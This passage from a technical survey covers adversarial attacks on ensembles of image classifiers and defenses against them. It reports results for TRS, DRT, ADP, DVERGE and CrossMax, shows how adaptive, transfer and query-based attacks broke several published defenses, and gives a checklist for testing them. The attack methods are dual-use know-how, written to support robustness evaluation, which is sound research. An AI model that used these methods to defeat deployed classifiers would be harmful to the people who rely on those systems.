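λ_a · |CS(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max( ‖∇L_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖ )

The first term is the absolute cosine similarity, so training aims for perpendicular gradients. The absolute value avoids rewarding opposite gradients, which would make the members contradict each other. The second term uses six PGD steps to search a per-pixel neighborhood of the image for the point x̂ where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there. The neighborhood grows during training.

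Small gradients throughout the neighborhood also limit how far an attacker can raise each member's loss, whether or not the members differ, so experiments need to separate the effects of the two terms. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-20 ensembles under 50-step PGD when the attacker has full access to the ensemble.

| Penalty used in training | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
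|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine similarity, and gradient length at the image itself | 30.2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient length in the neighborhood only | 80.7 | 13.8 |
| Both TRS terms | 85.1 | 15.1 |

Perpendicular gradients alone gave no robustness. Added to smoothness, they brought 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

The researchers also repeated the DVERGE test with attacks transferred from undefended ensembles, using 18 attempts per image instead of 30. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

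| Method | Clean images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.1 | 11.3 | 2.1 | 139 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 49.8 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 350 |
| TRS | 86.7 | 65.8 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 1,292 |

TRS resisted these attacks best, especially at large budgets, but had the lowest clean accuracy and took almost four times as long to train as DVERGE. None of the source ensembles had a defense, so an attacker who also trained with TRS might do better.

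On CIFAR-10, TRS loses most of its advantage when the ensemble members also undergo adversarial training. Among images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack, adversarial training alone kept 93.9% correct under transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, and adding TRS raised this to 94.9%. But on MNIST, adding TRS raised the figure from 8.1% to 98.5% at ε = 0.4, twice the budget used in adversarial training.

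### Certified ensembles

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a radius r can change a model's answer, whoever the attacker is. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions for an ensemble that takes a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Let mⱼ be member j's margin, the probability it gives the correct class minus the probability it gives some other class, and let the weights wⱼ add up to 1. If the members' probabilities are β-smooth and the ensemble is right on the clean input, then:

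- The ensemble is robust within r if ‖Σ wⱼ∇mⱼ‖ ≤ (1/r) Σ wⱼmⱼ − βr for every other class.
- It can be robust within r only if ‖Σ wⱼ∇mⱼ‖ ≤ (1/r) Σ wⱼmⱼ + βr for every other class.

When β = 0, the conditions coincide, and N perpendicular gradients of equal length again multiply the radius by √N. Curvature reduces the guaranteed gain. For example, if every margin is 0.5 and every gradient has length 1, five perpendicular members raise the radius from 0.5 to 1.12 when β = 0, but from 0.41 to 0.65 when β = 0.5.

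The paper calls diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary" for a robust ensemble. But its conditions concern the length of the summed gradient, so identical models with short gradients can also satisfy them. The researchers respond that relying only on shorter gradients limits what a model can learn. Their training method, DRT, therefore rewards large margins and penalizes the length of the summed margin gradients for each pair of models. This penalty favors both shorter gradients and gradients that point in more opposed directions.

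The certificates come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified Euclidean radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images with a correct answer and a certificate for the stated radius. The models in all three rows were adversarially trained on noisy images, and each ensemble has three members.

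| Model | CIFAR-10, r = 0 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.5 | ImageNet, r = 0 | ImageNet, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.9 | 21.9 | 54.6 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary average | 71.8 | 24.2 | 55.2 | 28.2 |
| Average with DRT | 72.6 | 30.3 | 49.8 | 30.4 |

This is the best evidence for gradient diversity. An ordinary ensemble gained little, while DRT added six points at the larger radius on CIFAR-10. The gradient penalty mattered most at large radii, where DRT beat adapted versions of GAL and ADP by 6 to 10 points. But on ImageNet, DRT gained only about two points at r = 2 and lost more than five at r = 0.

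An ensemble can also increase the radius without diversity training. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) weights the members so that some of their sensitivities to the input cancel when summed. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) attributes the gain to averaging, which makes predictions vary less under noise and so raises p. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.82.

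Sadig and colleagues measured the effect of using different noise levels in a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble. With σ = 0.25 and the same voting rule, replacing equal levels with different ones raised certified accuracy at r = 0.75 from 31% to 36% but lowered it at r = 0 from 79% to 76%.

Models in an ensemble can also differ in which mistakes they resist. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, trained digit classifiers that each resist only certain confusions, such as mistaking an even digit for another digit. They could certify 72.7% of MNIST test images for a single model trained to resist every confusion, 78.1% for an average of two specialized models, and 85.6% for an average of ten.

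A certificate for the average also guarantees that no perturbation makes every member choose the same wrong class, because the average would then choose that class too. A system that answers only when its members agree would therefore never give a wrong answer on a certified image, although an attacker could still make it refuse to answer.

Certificates for individual members do not always combine this easily. A cascade consults its members in order and returns the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) showed that the usual certificate for a cascade is unsound. Even if the second member certifies "cat" for an image, the first member may certify "dog" for a slightly altered version, and the cascade will then return "dog".

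## Testing an ensemble with attacks designed for it

Most ensembles have no certificate of robustness, so the evidence that they are robust comes from attacks that failed. A weak attack can fail even against a vulnerable ensemble, so a tester needs adaptive attacks, which are designed around how the particular ensemble reaches its decision.

In this section's tests, the attacker has full access to the ensemble's weights. The tests also matter to a defender who keeps the weights secret, because an attacker can run the same attacks on a similar ensemble and transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the defender's.

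### Three combinations of weak defenses

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defenses could add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colors and on a copy smoothed by a median filter. If the three predictions differ too much, the system flags the image as an attack. Reducing the colors should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few.
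- An ensemble of specialists has one general digit classifier and 20 others, each trained on a subset of the digits. The subsets depend on which digits attacks tend to confuse. Disagreement among the classifiers signals an attack.
- The last combination consists of three attack detectors from separate papers, which He and colleagues put together themselves. The system flags an image if any detector does.

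Feature squeezing had achieved a reported detection accuracy of 99.74%, but against attackers who didn't know about the detector. He et al. designed attacks that took the defense into account. For an ensemble of three detectors, they used the highest detector output as the score for an extra class, "attack". Any ordinary attack that avoided this class then evaded all three detectors.

They searched for the smallest change that would beat each defense. The table gives the average Euclidean length of that change, with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, so a larger number means a stronger defense.

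| Combination | Images | No defense | Strongest component alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded on every image. On MNIST, squeezing forced the attacker to make a change 3.4 times as large, but color reduction alone accounted for most of that increase. On CIFAR-10, beating the combination took less distortion than beating color reduction alone. An image that passes the combined check will usually beat color reduction alone too, so the search against color reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked.

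The detectors failed together because attacks transferred between them. Examples crafted to evade Gong and colleagues' detector also evaded Feinman and colleagues' detector 96% of the time, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 21%. An attacker can therefore do much better by choosing the right detector to attack first.

### How ADP went from 48% to zero

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences, including three ensembles, and broke all of them. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack built for an older defense.

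ADP trains ensemble members to differ in their wrong-class predictions. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual perturbation budget. Two of their other results looked odd. At ε = 0.02, ADP beat a strong adversarially trained model, 30.4% to 27.8%, and PGD tended to fool the ensemble less often than the same attack without its random start.

Both oddities suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. They took ten steps of ε/10, so no pixel could move more than ε from where it started. A pixel that started near one end of its allowed range couldn't reach the other end, which may be why the random start made the attack weaker. Tramèr and colleagues used the designers' code and model and improved the attack one change at a time.

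| Change to the attack, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, B&B | 5% |
| Several repeats of B&B on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. It had converged but still missed adversarial examples on some images. The B&B attack, named after Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back toward the original. ADP's designers had used many attacks, but several were similar to PGD and were likely to fail on the same images.

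### Error-correcting codes and mixed precision

The second ensemble was based on an idea from data transmission. Each class gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one digit of it. If "cat" is 1011 and the members output 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the third member is wrong, but the ensemble still predicts "cat" as long as no other codeword is closer to the outputs. Its designers hoped that members with different tasks would not all fail on the same perturbation.

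Its designers reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure was too high, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The designers had taken the decline in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have fallen much further.

The cause was numerical. The code mapped each member's score to the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to class probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Rounding in these steps can destroy the gradient. For example, a score of 20 becomes 0.999999998, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, where the computed slope is zero.

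Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, then ran an attack that lowered the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the wrong classes. Accuracy fell below 20%. When they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, it fell below 5%.

The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their weights and internal values with only two or four bits. Its designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the much smaller ε = 0.031. The attack worked even though its loss did not match a majority vote, which two members can decide by agreeing, whatever the third predicts. Against a different kind of ensemble, an attack with the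 same mismatch missed most of the weakness.

### When the loss does not match the decision

A randomized ensemble picks one member at random for each input. The attacker doesn't know which one, so the natural attack is PGD on the average of the members' losses. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proved that this attack can miss adversarial examples even when the members are linear.

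In a small example, two ensemble members have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and each makes an error once a perturbation moves its score by more than 0.8. The attacker can use a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of up to 1, either directing it all at one member or splitting it equally between the two.

| Perturbation | Shift in each member's score | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
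| All on the first member | 1 and 0 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Split equally | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.65 | 100% |

The split perturbation has the higher loss but fools neither member. An attacker who maximizes the average loss will choose it and conclude that the ensemble is robust. Training members to have different gradients makes this mistake more likely, so a diversity method can raise measured accuracy without making the ensemble harder to fool.

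Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. For each, it computes a change to the input meant to fool that member and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They tested it on a two-member CIFAR-10 ensemble whose second member had trained on adversarial examples from the first. At ε = 8/255, the ensemble had 61.1% accuracy under PGD on the average loss and 40.7% under ARC. The first member alone, an ordinary adversarially trained network, had 45.7%, so adding the second had made the system less robust. An ensemble that picks one of three DVERGE members at random had 43.4% accuracy under PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

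An earlier warning sign was that giving PGD ten random restarts raised the two-member ensemble's measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. The more thorough search found higher losses but fooled the ensemble less often, which should not happen if the loss reflects the ensemble's decisions. Even ARC's figures are only upper limits on accuracy under attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) modified ARC and got a stronger attack on ensembles that pick every member equally often.

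*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) describes a related problem with ensembles that average their members' outputs. Diverse gradients partly cancel when an attack adds them up, although fooling a minority of members is often enough to fool the ensemble. The paper's attack usually needed to fool three of eight members when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged raw scores.

MORA concentrates on ensemble members that are correct but less confident. It weights each member's gradient by how much a change in that member's score would affect the ensemble's decision. When the ensemble averages probabilities, a member that gives the correct class 99% and the runner-up 1% gets a relative weight of 0.02, one split 60% to 40% gets 0.48, and one that is already wrong gets zero.

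The next table gives the results in percent for eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. The last three columns show accuracy under MORA for different ways of combining the same members.

| Defense | Clean images | Earlier test, averaged probabilities | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.5 | 20.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GAL | 92.5 | 56.3 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 |
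| DVERGE | 91.7 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 60.5 |
| TRS | 73.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 10.7 | 18.2 |

GAL lost half of its reported accuracy, while DVERGE lost very little. Yu and colleagues had to retrain TRS themselves and got a clean accuracy well below its designers' figure, so the table may understate its robustness. Every defense was most robust when the ensemble averaged raw scores, although the designers had all averaged probabilities. A defender can make that change without retraining anything, but most of the defenses still had an accuracy at or near zero at the larger budget of ε = 0.02.

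### Random choice and the standard attack suite

Many papers now test defenses with AutoAttack. It needs no tuning, which makes results comparable, but it cannot adapt to an unusual design. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built an ensemble that shows how badly AutoAttack's results can mislead.

Researchers put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The front end barely altered the images, so clean accuracy stayed the same, but gradient attacks almost stopped working. The accuracy of an otherwise undefended ResNet-18 under PGD rose from 0% to 88%.

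The researchers built the ensemble from three classifiers with light adversarial training, each with a front end, and picked one at random for each prediction. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept 90.8% accuracy under an AutoAttack variant for randomized models. Each front end returned nearly the same image it received, so for the adaptive attack the researchers crafted examples on the classifiers alone and submitted them to the full system, where accuracy was 18.2%.

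The ensemble's random choices made gradient masking harder to detect. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses queries instead of gradients, which cut the accuracy of a single model with a front end to 41.0%. It barely lowered the ensemble's accuracy, because the outputs kept changing from one query to the next. There was still a clear sign of masking in a plot of accuracy against perturbation budget, where the accuracy of front-end models stayed above zero even at ε = 1, a budget that lets an attacker replace the image with any other.

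An attack must account for a defense's randomness even when the defense has no front end. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested Mixup Inference, which blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's answers. Its designers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. The re-test instead averaged the gradients at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same model without the defense.

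### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that builds an ensemble from a single network. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, feeds them in together, and trains a small classifier on each of many internal layers. A rule called CrossMax normalizes the layers' scores and takes the third-highest score across layers for each class, so one fooled layer can't determine the answer. The defense needs no adversarial training. Attacks on it also produce patterns that people see as the target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

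In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original tests were reliable. They replaced the network's final layer with one that guaranteed every input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness. They then plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random noise fixed.

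Their own attack, at ε = 8/255, used only known techniques. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack, each row adding to the PGD row | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Crafted with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
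| Further tuning and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Combining this with a second attack gave 10.9% and 13.6%. Replacing CrossMax with an average caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. The examples worked better than a direct attack even though they had to transfer from the simplified model to the real one, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradients.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the evaluation put the defense's accuracy near zero, and Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its perturbation budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. For the new version, the attack saved its images to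 disk, and a separate program checked them against the original images and the original defense.

Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, which he considers much stronger than the demonstration version in the first evaluation. That is better than 13.6% but far below the 47.9% measured with AutoAttack. He also objects to the perturbation budget. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of classes to choose from, and most people gave the same wrong answers as the model. It is odd to count a perturbation as the model's failure if it also changes what people see. Two images are little evidence, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had any recognizable meaning.

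### Ensembles of adversarially trained members

Ensembles remain robust in these tests when their members are individually robust. Yu and colleagues also attacked DVERGE ensembles that had adversarial training added, using ε = 0.03, three times the budget of their main comparison.

| Members | Clean images | AutoAttack, averaged probabilities | MORA, averaged probabilities | MORA, majority vote |
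|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.2 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 34.0 |

Here the attack designed for ensembles found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed, so the figures of 39% to 43% are much more believable than those for GAL or ADP. The finding also gives some support to CEAT's result under AutoAttack, since CEAT's members are adversarially trained too.

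The robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 5 to 8 points below that of DVERGE without adversarial training. Adding members makes each prediction slower, and it also lowered adversarial accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness, but clean accuracy rose by about as much as adversarial accuracy fell, so the larger ensembles may just have traded one for the other.

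Any benefit from diversity is harder to show against an attacker with full access. In tests by DVERGE's designers, adding DVERGE to adversarial training made an eight-member ensemble less robust to such an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several defenses whose designers had combined them with adversarial training. They blame weak attacks during training. If the attack can't find the combined system's adversarial examples, the system doesn't learn to resist them.

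Boytsov and colleagues tested architectural diversity by adversarially training three quite different networks, without front ends, and picking one at random for each prediction. At a training budget of 8/255, the members averaged 52% accuracy when PGD attacked them individually, while the ensemble's accuracy under PGD was 64%. Under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choices, the ensemble's accuracy was 47%, so the apparent 12-point gain from random choice had come from the weaker attack.

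### A checklist for the tester

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they conclude that nobody can automate the design of attacks for specific defenses. The tests below are therefore a minimum, because passing one rules out only a particular mistake.

| Warning sign | Test | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is still falling as the attack takes more steps | Increase steps, step size and restarts until accuracy levels off | This attack has converged, though another may do better |
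| All the attacks are variants of PGD | Add one that searches differently, such as B&B | The result does not depend on one search method |
| Accuracy beats guessing at a huge budget | Plot accuracy for budgets up to the largest possible | The attack succeeds where adversarial examples must exist |
| The code contains rounding, repeated logarithms or an unusual combining rule | Craft examples with that part removed or simplified, then submit them to the full system | That part is probably not just hiding gradients |
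| A more thorough search raises measured accuracy | Attack members individually and score the actual decision | The loss is a fair guide to success |
| Answers change from run to run | Average gradients over many random draws at every step | Noise alone does not explain the attack's failures |
| The attack fails and nobody knows why | Run it on a modified model with known adversarial examples | The attack can work on a model of this kind |
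| A new attack succeeds almost everywhere | Have a separate program check the saved images against the budget | The successes are real |
| The ensemble looks better than its members | Run the same attacks on the best member alone | The combination adds something |

The budget plot is worth including even in a short test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that results at a single fixed ε are fragile, because a failed attack and a robust model give the same number. For the error-correcting-code ensemble and the front-end models, the result at the usual budget looked excellent, and only tests at larger budgets showed that it was impossible.

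## Testing with stronger transferred attacks and with queries

An attacker without the target's weights can still improve on the attacks these defenses were first tested against, either by crafting examples that transfer better or by querying the target. Some of the defenses lose most of their reported accuracy under one or the other.

### Crafting examples that transfer better

An iterative attack tends to overfit its source model. Each extra step exploits details of that model's loss, so the adversarial example becomes stronger against the source and often weaker against other models. Three changes to the attack reduce this overfitting.

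The first is momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the gradient at each step with a running sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel according to the sign of gₜ₊₁. Transfer was best near μ = 1, where all past gradients count equally. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, an ordinary attack reverses direction at the third step, while the momentum attack keeps moving the pixel in the same direction because the sum is still 0.5.

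*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced input diversity, which changes the image at random before computing each gradient, for example by shrinking it slightly and padding the edges. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on the source model's peculiarities.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) introduced translation-invariant smoothing in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They observed that defended classifiers base their answers on different regions of an image than undefended ones do, so a perturbation tied to exact positions transfers poorly. They therefore craft one perturbation for many shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to 10 pixels each way give 21 × 21 = 441 copies, but a small shift barely changes the gradient, so the attack computes the gradient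 once and blurs it instead of computing it for every copy. For example, if three neighboring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 3, and the blur weights them ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes 1, so the attack brightens the middle pixel instead of darkening it.

### Results on the released ImageNet models

Tramèr's group released its three ensemble-trained ImageNet models, which became standard targets for new attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues tested them at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 images that every model in the study classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each model. The single-source attacks were crafted on an undefended Inception ResNet v2, and the six-source attacks on four undefended models and the two ensemble-trained models other than the target.

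| Target | FGSM, one source | Iterative, one source | Momentum, one source | Iterative, six sources | Momentum, six sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two static models | 13.1 | 8.9 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
| Inception v3, three static models | 12.1 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two static models | 7.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

Momentum at least doubled the iterative attack's success rate in every row. Adding sources also raised the success rate, which depended on how the sources were combined. In a separate test with three undefended sources, averaging their raw scores fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses.

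The type of limit on the perturbation also made a difference. When Dong, Liao and colleagues capped its Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel, the six-source momentum attack succeeded on 56.4% to 66.5% of images. They set the cap at the length the perturbation would have if every pixel changed by 16. This allows every perturbation that the per-pixel limit does, and also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

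A later attack combined input diversity with momentum and several source models. It averaged 73.0% success against the top defenses and official baselines of the NIPS 2017 contest, 6.6 points above the contest's best attack. Dong, Pang and colleagues added smoothing, and their best attack averaged 82% against eight defenses, including the three ensemble-trained models. Its average against those three must have been at least about 52%, because its success against the other five could not have exceeded 100%.

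### Whether the original claim survives

The results in the table above are consistent with the original measurements. FGSM fooled the three models on 7.5% to 13.1% of images, close to the 7 to 10 points of error that the worst of Tramèr's 20 attacks had added. The results also don't contradict the generalization theorem, because its guarantee is weak against a future attacker who differs much from the training attackers.

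The results refute the broader claim that ensemble adversarial training makes a model robust to any attacker who lacks its weights. Attacks from source models not used in training explain only part of the failure. The Inception v3 with three static models had trained on single-step examples from an undefended Inception ResNet v2, yet momentum raised the success rate of attacks from that same source from 12.1% to 20.9%. Defenders cannot hold attackers to the algorithms of 2017, so a guarantee that assumes attackers will stay close to those algorithms has little practical value.

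PubDef did better against these techniques. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with 264 attacks, including some that used momentum, input diversity and smoothing, separately and in combination. The strongest attack on ImageNet combined versions of all three, and PubDef still had 63.0% accuracy against it, although it was trained only on PGD attacks.

A tester who uses only small images may miss the improvement from these techniques. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks using momentum or input diversity transferred better than the basic iterative attack on ImageNet but no better on CIFAR-10. Dong, Fu and colleagues suspect that the basic attack overfits the source model more when the image has more pixels to adjust.

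### Attacks that see scores and attacks that see decisions

In a score-based query attack, the target model returns the probability of each class, so the attacker can tell whether a small change has helped even when the predicted class stays the same. In a decision-based query attack, the target returns only the predicted class. The attacker usually starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it toward the original image while keeping it misclassified.

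Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient from pairs of queries. NES, for example, uses random directions u and computes

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [J(x + σu) − J(x − σu)] / 2σ · u

Here J is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and the attacker changes the image to shrink this gap. The benchmark used q = 100 directions, so each estimate takes 200 queries, and its limit of 20,000 queries per image allows 100 steps. Another attack, 𝒩ATTACK, learns a probability distribution around the image instead of estimating a gradient. Most samples from this distribution fool the target.

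The benchmark covered both ADP, the ensemble method that diversifies wrong-class predictions, and random self-ensemble, which adds noise to one network and averages its predictions. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at ε = 8/255.

| Model | Clean images | Worst of four transferred attacks | NES | 𝒩ATTACK | Iterative, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
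| ADP | 94.1 | 70.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 70.0 | 65.5 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 48.6 | 23.5 |

The transferred attacks are almost no use for comparing the models here. They were made on an adversarially trained network, and they fooled the undefended model no more often than they fooled the PGD-trained one. Anyone relying on that column alone would conclude that no defense was necessary. The query-based attacks separate the models clearly. ADP kept 2.4% accuracy under 𝒩ATTACK, less than under an iterative attack with full access to the model, which is again a sign of gradient masking.

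Random self-ensemble had the highest accuracy under NES because its scores change randomly from one query to the next. If the true slope in some direction is 5 and σ = 0.001, the scores at NES's two probes should differ by 0.01. If noise shifts each score by about 0.1, the slope estimate is mostly noise. 𝒩ATTACK samples much further from the image, where the true differences in score are larger, and it cut the same model's accuracy from 79.7% to 48.6%. Much of the apparent robustness to queries therefore came from the choice of attack.

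On ImageNet, the benchmark included one of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 models. Two defenses that randomize the input were more accurate than the other models, including the ensemble-trained one, in most of the score-based and decision-based tests. Dong, Fu and colleagues still rate PGD adversarial training as the most robust defense overall.

They also warn against ranking defenses at a single setting. Under full access, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did better than the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.05 but worse at ε = 0.15. For query-based attacks, they recommend plotting accuracy against the number of queries as well as the perturbation budget.

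### PubDef under queries

PubDef's results show why the number of queries matters. PubDef has no robustness to attackers with full access. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it against queries with the Square attack, a score-based method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. They then added Gaussian noise to each input before classification, a defense that Zeyu Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

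| Noise σ | Training | Clean images | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | Adversarial training | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| 0 | PubDef | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 92.0 | 71.0 | 53.2 |
| 0.01 | Adversarial training | 85.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| 0.01 | PubDef | 92.6 | 81.4 | 75.6 |
| 0.02 | Ordinary | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| 0.02 | Adversarial training | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
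| 0.02 | PubDef | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

Without noise, PubDef is far weaker than the adversarially trained model after 1,000 queries. With noise, the two are within a point of each other, and PubDef keeps higher clean accuracy. PubDef's training also helps, since an undefended model with the same noise is 14 to 22 points worse after 1,000 queries.

This is the best available case for dividing the work between training and system controls. PubDef's training defends against attacks prepared offline, noise defends against queries, and secrecy protects the weights. But noise shrinks PubDef's accuracy advantage over adversarial training on clean images, from 10.8 points without noise to 7.4 at σ = 0.01 and 3.9 at σ = 0.02. It barely lowers the adversarially trained model's accuracy, because that model's answers already change little when the input changes. If the system needs the stronger noise,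 PubDef therefore loses most of its appeal.

Each part was also tested separately. The 88.6% accuracy under transferred attacks was measured on the model without noise, while the Square attack was run on the model with noise. Neither test covers hybrid attacks, which use queries to refine a transferred example.

### Whether the noise itself withstands an adaptive attack

Sitawarin and colleagues followed the evaluation procedure of the noise defense's designers and report no attack built to defeat the noise. An obvious attack of this kind would send each query several times and average the answers. Ten repeats reduce the random variation by a factor of √10, or about 3, and let an attacker with 1,000 queries test 100 different images. If averaging removed the effect of the noise completely, PubDef's accuracy would be near the 55.2% it has after 100 noise-free queries, not 75.6% or 79.8%. With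 10,000 queries it would be near 8.8%. These estimates are pessimistic, because ten repeats leave some variation and the averaged model may be somewhat more robust than the original. They still suggest that noise mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs, so a defender who relies on it also needs to limit queries.

A similar case gives reason to distrust the 79.8%. The randomized ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues, described in the previous section, also resisted a query-based attack because its outputs kept changing, but it fell to 18.2% when the researchers attacked it another way.

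Without noise, results on the other datasets were similar to those on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 queries, PubDef kept 0.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly below the undefended model's 1.8%, and 32.3% on ImageNet. Adversarial training kept 41.0% on CIFAR-100 and 57.6% on ImageNet.

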